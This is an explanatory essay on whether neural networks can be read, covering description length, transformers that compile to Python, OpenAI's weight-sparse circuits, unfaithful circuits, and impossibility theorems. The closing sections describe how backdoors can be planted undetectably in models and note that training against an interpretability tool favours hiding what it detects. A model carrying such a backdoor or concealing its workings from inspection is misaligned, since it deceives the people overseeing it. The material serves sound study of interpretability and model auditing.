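Hendrycks and Hiscott's most concrete argument is about size. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while a person can keep in mind about a paragraph, which is less than a kilobyte. If a paragraph could capture the model's behaviour, they argue, developers could probably make the model vastly smaller.

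A model with a billion weights takes up 2 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. The table assumes six bytes per English word, a reading speed of 250 words a minute and 2,000 working hours a year.

| Length of the description | Words | Time to read it once |
|---|---|---|
| One kilobyte for the whole model | 170 | 40 seconds |
| A thousandth of the size of the weights | 330,000 | 22 hours |
| Ten words for every thousand weights | 10 million | 4 months |
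| The same size as the weights | 330 million | 11 years |
| Ten words for every weight | 10 billion | 330 years |

Existing feature labels are relatively long. At ten words each, labels for the 30 million features that Ameisen and colleagues extracted from Claude 3.5 Haiku would total 300 million words and take ten years to read. That total excludes descriptions of the connections between the features.

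Hendrycks and Hiscott are right that no one could hold such a description in their head, but the same is true of the source code of any large program. Programmers still call that code readable if they can find the part they need and follow it. To understand `charge_fee`, a programmer needs the definition of an account and the one-line function `available`, and can ignore the rest of the bank's software. A description that takes ten years to read could be just as usable if it had a good index, and language models could write most of it and look things up in it. One reader who replied to Gao expects ambitious interpretability to take perhaps ten years of work and a lot of AI labour.

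The connections between a large model's parts are a bigger obstacle to reading it than its length. Another reader objected that nobody can fully trust an answer about one part of a model without showing that nothing hidden elsewhere changes it. A programmer can usually limit that search, because a function can affect only the data it can reach. In an ordinary network, though, a neuron can influence almost everything in later layers. When an experimenter switches off one part of a network, other parts may also partly compensate, making it appear less important than it was.

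A shorter description also has to leave something out. "This part looks up state capitals" is brief because it doesn't list the capitals. A reader can predict from it that the model will name a capital, but not which ones it will get wrong. Hendrycks and Hiscott point out that risks often arise in such rare cases. Someone studying how the model looks up facts may accept the omission, but someone certifying that the model never does a certain thing can't.

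### Transformers that convert to Python

Researchers can also restrict a network during training so that the trained network is readable. In *Learning Transformer Programs* (2023), Friedman, Wettig and Chen trained transformers that can be converted into Python programs with exactly the same outputs.

Each variable in these transformers has its own slots, as in Tracr's. An attention head can compare only one pair of variables and fetch only one variable, and at each position it must attend to a single other position. The layers that process each position separately are lookup tables. Training adjusts a probability for each possible choice, such as which variable a head reads. After training, the most likely choices become final, and fixed rules turn them into code.

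One network learned to find a letter's earlier occurrence and give the number that followed it. The code for its first attention head includes these lines:

```python
def predicate_1(q_position, k_position):
    if q_position in {1, 9}:
        return k_position == 0
    if q_position in {2}:
        return k_position == 1
    ...
    if q_position in {7}:
        return k_position == 6
```

The head looks at the previous position, which D-RASP would write as `k==q-1`. In this code, the reader has to spot that pattern across several branches and then work out whether the exception at position 9 ever matters. The code is perfectly faithful and runs in an ordinary debugger, but it is harder to read than it could be.

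Friedman and colleagues report that their networks did about as well as standard transformers of similar size on tasks such as sorting, classifying text and finding names in text. But both kinds of network were small, and training is harder when every choice must be all or nothing. The Discrete Transformer in *Weights to Code* is a later version of the same idea.

### OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers

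In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) used a looser restriction. They forced most of the network's weights to be zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections, but did not otherwise restrict what the network could compute.

The network has almost the same design as GPT-2 and learns from Python code. After every training step, the procedure keeps the largest weights in each matrix and sets the others to zero. It keeps all the weights at first and usually cuts them to the target number halfway through training. In the sparsest networks, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

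To find circuits, the researchers wrote 20 tasks in which the network must choose between two continuations of a piece of code. They then pruned the network much as D-RASP's developers did, but with a switch on every node. A node is a single neuron or one of the channels through which layers exchange information, and switching it off fixes it at its average value over the training data. The method keeps as few nodes as possible while holding the loss on the task at 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% (e^−0.15) for the right answer.

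The resulting circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those from an ordinary network that predicts code equally well. The remaining nodes were enough to do the task, and removing only those nodes from the full network made it do much worse.

The simplest circuit closes strings. Python code that opens a string with a double quotation mark has to close it with another, and likewise for single ones. The circuit works in two steps:

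1. In the first per-position layer, one neuron is active on any opening quotation mark. A second neuron is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. At the end of the string, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second. A positive value produces a double mark and a negative one a single mark.

The complete circuit has nine connections. Its two neurons and two attention channels have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, so a reader could check each one for anything she had missed. Being able to check them all is a better answer to the objection about hidden structure than a shorter description would be, at least for this circuit.

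Another circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages the result over all the tokens so far and treats a high average as a sign of a nested list. If each opening bracket counts as 1, two of them in 10 tokens average 0.2, but two in 40 tokens average only 0.05. A reader can therefore predict that the network will treat a very long nested list as flat. The researchers tested the full network and it made this mistake, as did ordinary networks of similar ability. (The D-RASP bracket counter avoids the problem by using the start marker as its unit.) Few interpretability results pass such a direct test of understanding, in which the prediction concerns inputs unlike those used to find the circuit.

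The six channels in the main part of this circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and nodes that the researchers left out of their explanation have another 1,217. Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could trace the circuit without knowing the task in advance. They worked through only three circuits by hand, which they chose because they looked simple, and each took about a day. In a comment on Gao's forum post about the paper, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo assumed that a model's high-level goals would involve far more than a couple of neurons and attention channels.

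### The cost of sparse weights

A sparse network needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as an ordinary one of comparable ability, both to train and to run. Making a network of fixed size sparser also makes it less capable. A larger network with the same number of nonzero weights is both more capable and easier to interpret, but the researchers could not achieve both gains beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, still lists this limit and the extra computing power as unsolved problems.

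Gao calls the expense a "terrible cost" in *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, and he doesn't expect anyone to build leading models this way. He and his colleagues instead propose to train a series of sparse networks up to the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and look for patterns that recur in ordinary models.

They have also tried to connect a sparse network to an ordinary one with "bridges", which translate the activations of each into those of the other at every layer. When they changed the sparse network's channel for quotation mark type and translated the change into the ordinary network, it became much more likely to write a single mark after a double one. A second test, with the colon after `while True`, had a weaker effect. These results are preliminary and come from four-layer networks.

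Ordinary networks may also need less conversion than researchers thought. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that circuits made of plain neurons can be as sparse as circuits made of sparse autoencoder features.

A full description of a sparse network would also be shorter. If only one in 1,000 of a network's billion weights is nonzero, describing the remaining million in ten words each would take 10 million words instead of 10 billion. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether a language model can write such descriptions. They set one weight to zero, found the places in a text where the network's predictions changed most, and had Gemini 3 Flash write up to 100 short Python functions to identify those places. One weight, for instance, mattered mostly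 near words such as "called" and "shouted".

They then tested the best function by restoring the weight only where the function applied. This had to undo at least 75% of the damage, and restoring the weight everywhere else had to undo no more than 25%. The share of nonzero weights whose description passed reliably on new text was:

| Network | Weights with a reliable description |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse network, trained on code | 15% |
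| A sparse network trained on simple stories | 9.6% |
| An ordinary network trained on the same stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary language model | 0.4% |

Sparse training helps, but even in the best case 85% of the nonzero weights have no reliable description. The descriptions also cover when a weight matters but not what it contributes.

### A small circuit can misstate the model

In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (February 2026), Jacob Drori repeated OpenAI's experiment on small networks trained on simple stories. He confirmed that sparse networks usually have smaller circuits, but also found that the method for isolating circuits can produce ones the network doesn't use.

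One of his tasks was to complete sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", where the next word should be "him". In every example used to find the circuit, one name was male and the other female, so two rules give the right answer: use the pronoun for the first name, or use the opposite of the pronoun for the second. With two female names, the first rule correctly gives "her", but the second wrongly gives "him".

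The full network was right for 81% of sentences in which both names had the same gender, so it can't have relied on the second rule. Yet when Drori ran the method 100 times with different random starting points, many of the circuits that did well on the original examples followed only that rule. Reading one of these circuits would give someone a clear and simple account of something the network does not do. The rewritten `decode6` failed in the same way, despite passing all ten of its tests.

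In another test, Drori looked for circuits that put "when" after sentences about girls and "is" after sentences about boys. The network had never learned this nonsensical task, but the method found a circuit that did it with over 95% accuracy. That circuit had about 30 nodes, compared with about 10 for the real pronoun task. The method can apparently build a new mechanism out of the network's parts by switching off the right nodes.

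Drori switched nodes off by setting them to zero, whereas OpenAI's researchers set them to their average values. He thinks averages might have given more faithful circuits. He attributes his result to the method used to isolate circuits and draws no conclusion about sparse training. The result doesn't undermine the bracket circuit, because OpenAI's researchers confirmed their prediction about it on the full network.

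### What the theorems rule out

Mathematicians and cryptographers have proved that some programs and networks can't be read in certain ways. These proofs concern worst cases, and people sometimes overestimate what they show.

Rice's theorem, from 1953, is about what programs do, regardless of how they are written. Take the question whether a program returns 1 for at least one input. The theorem states that no procedure can answer this correctly for every program, and the same goes for any other question about a program's input-output behaviour, unless the answer is the same for all programs. The reason is visible in a short example:

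```python
def q(x):
    p()        # another program, which may never finish
    return 1
```

Here `q` returns 1 if and only if `p` finishes. A procedure that always answered the question about `q` could therefore determine whether any given program finishes, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

The theorem does not rule out proving facts about individual programs. Anyone can easily show that `charge_fee` returns 1 for some inputs, and an analysis tool can avoid mistakes by answering "don't know" in hard cases. The theorem also does not apply to a transformer that reads a limited input and predicts one token, because that always takes a fixed number of steps. Someone could try every input in principle, but not in practice. GPT-2 accepts up to 1,024 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,257, which makes about 10^4,814 full-length inputs. The theorem becomes relevant again if a model can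 write notes without limit, read them back and run other programs.

Barak, Goldreich and colleagues proved in 2001 that perfect obfuscation is impossible in general. A perfect obfuscator would produce a working program whose code reveals nothing beyond what people could learn by running it. They constructed programs that output a secret when given the code of any program that behaves the same way. Anyone who has the code of such a program, however scrambled, can get the secret by running the program on its own code, but someone who can only run the program has no suitable code to give it.

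This result favours the reader only slightly. It shows that obfuscation can't hide the secrets in some specially designed programs, but not that people can understand every obfuscated program. Cryptographers have since found ways to build a weaker kind of obfuscator, under assumptions that most of them accept. If two programs have the same size and behaviour, this obfuscator makes it practically impossible to tell which one the obfuscated code came from. The known methods are far too slow for ordinary software. Ordinary training isn't designed to hide anything, so neither result implies that trained networks are unreadable. But one of Gao's readers warned that if developers train a model against an interpretability tool's findings, the training favours changes that hide what the tool would detect.

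*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit on finding backdoors in neural networks by trying inputs. Suppose a bank pays a company to train a network that approves or rejects loans. The company could add a backdoor that reverses the decision when an application contains tiny changes that form a valid digital signature. To find such an application by trying inputs, someone would have to forge a signature, which cryptographers believe is infeasible. But someone who examined the weights might notice the part that checks signatures.

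For certain simple networks, the researchers also showed how to hide a backdoor from a person who has all the weights and the training data. The first layer of these networks is random, and training adjusts only what comes after it. A dishonest company can plant the backdoor by drawing the first layer's random numbers from a slightly distorted distribution. If a widely studied mathematical problem is as hard as cryptographers think, no efficient method can distinguish these numbers from properly drawn ones, so neither a person nor an AI could find the backdoor by reading the weights.

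The proof doesn't cover transformers trained in the usual way, which changes every layer, and it isn't evidence that such backdoors arise by accident. It also assumes that the company chooses the random numbers. The bank could prevent this particular trick by choosing them itself and running the training on its own computers.
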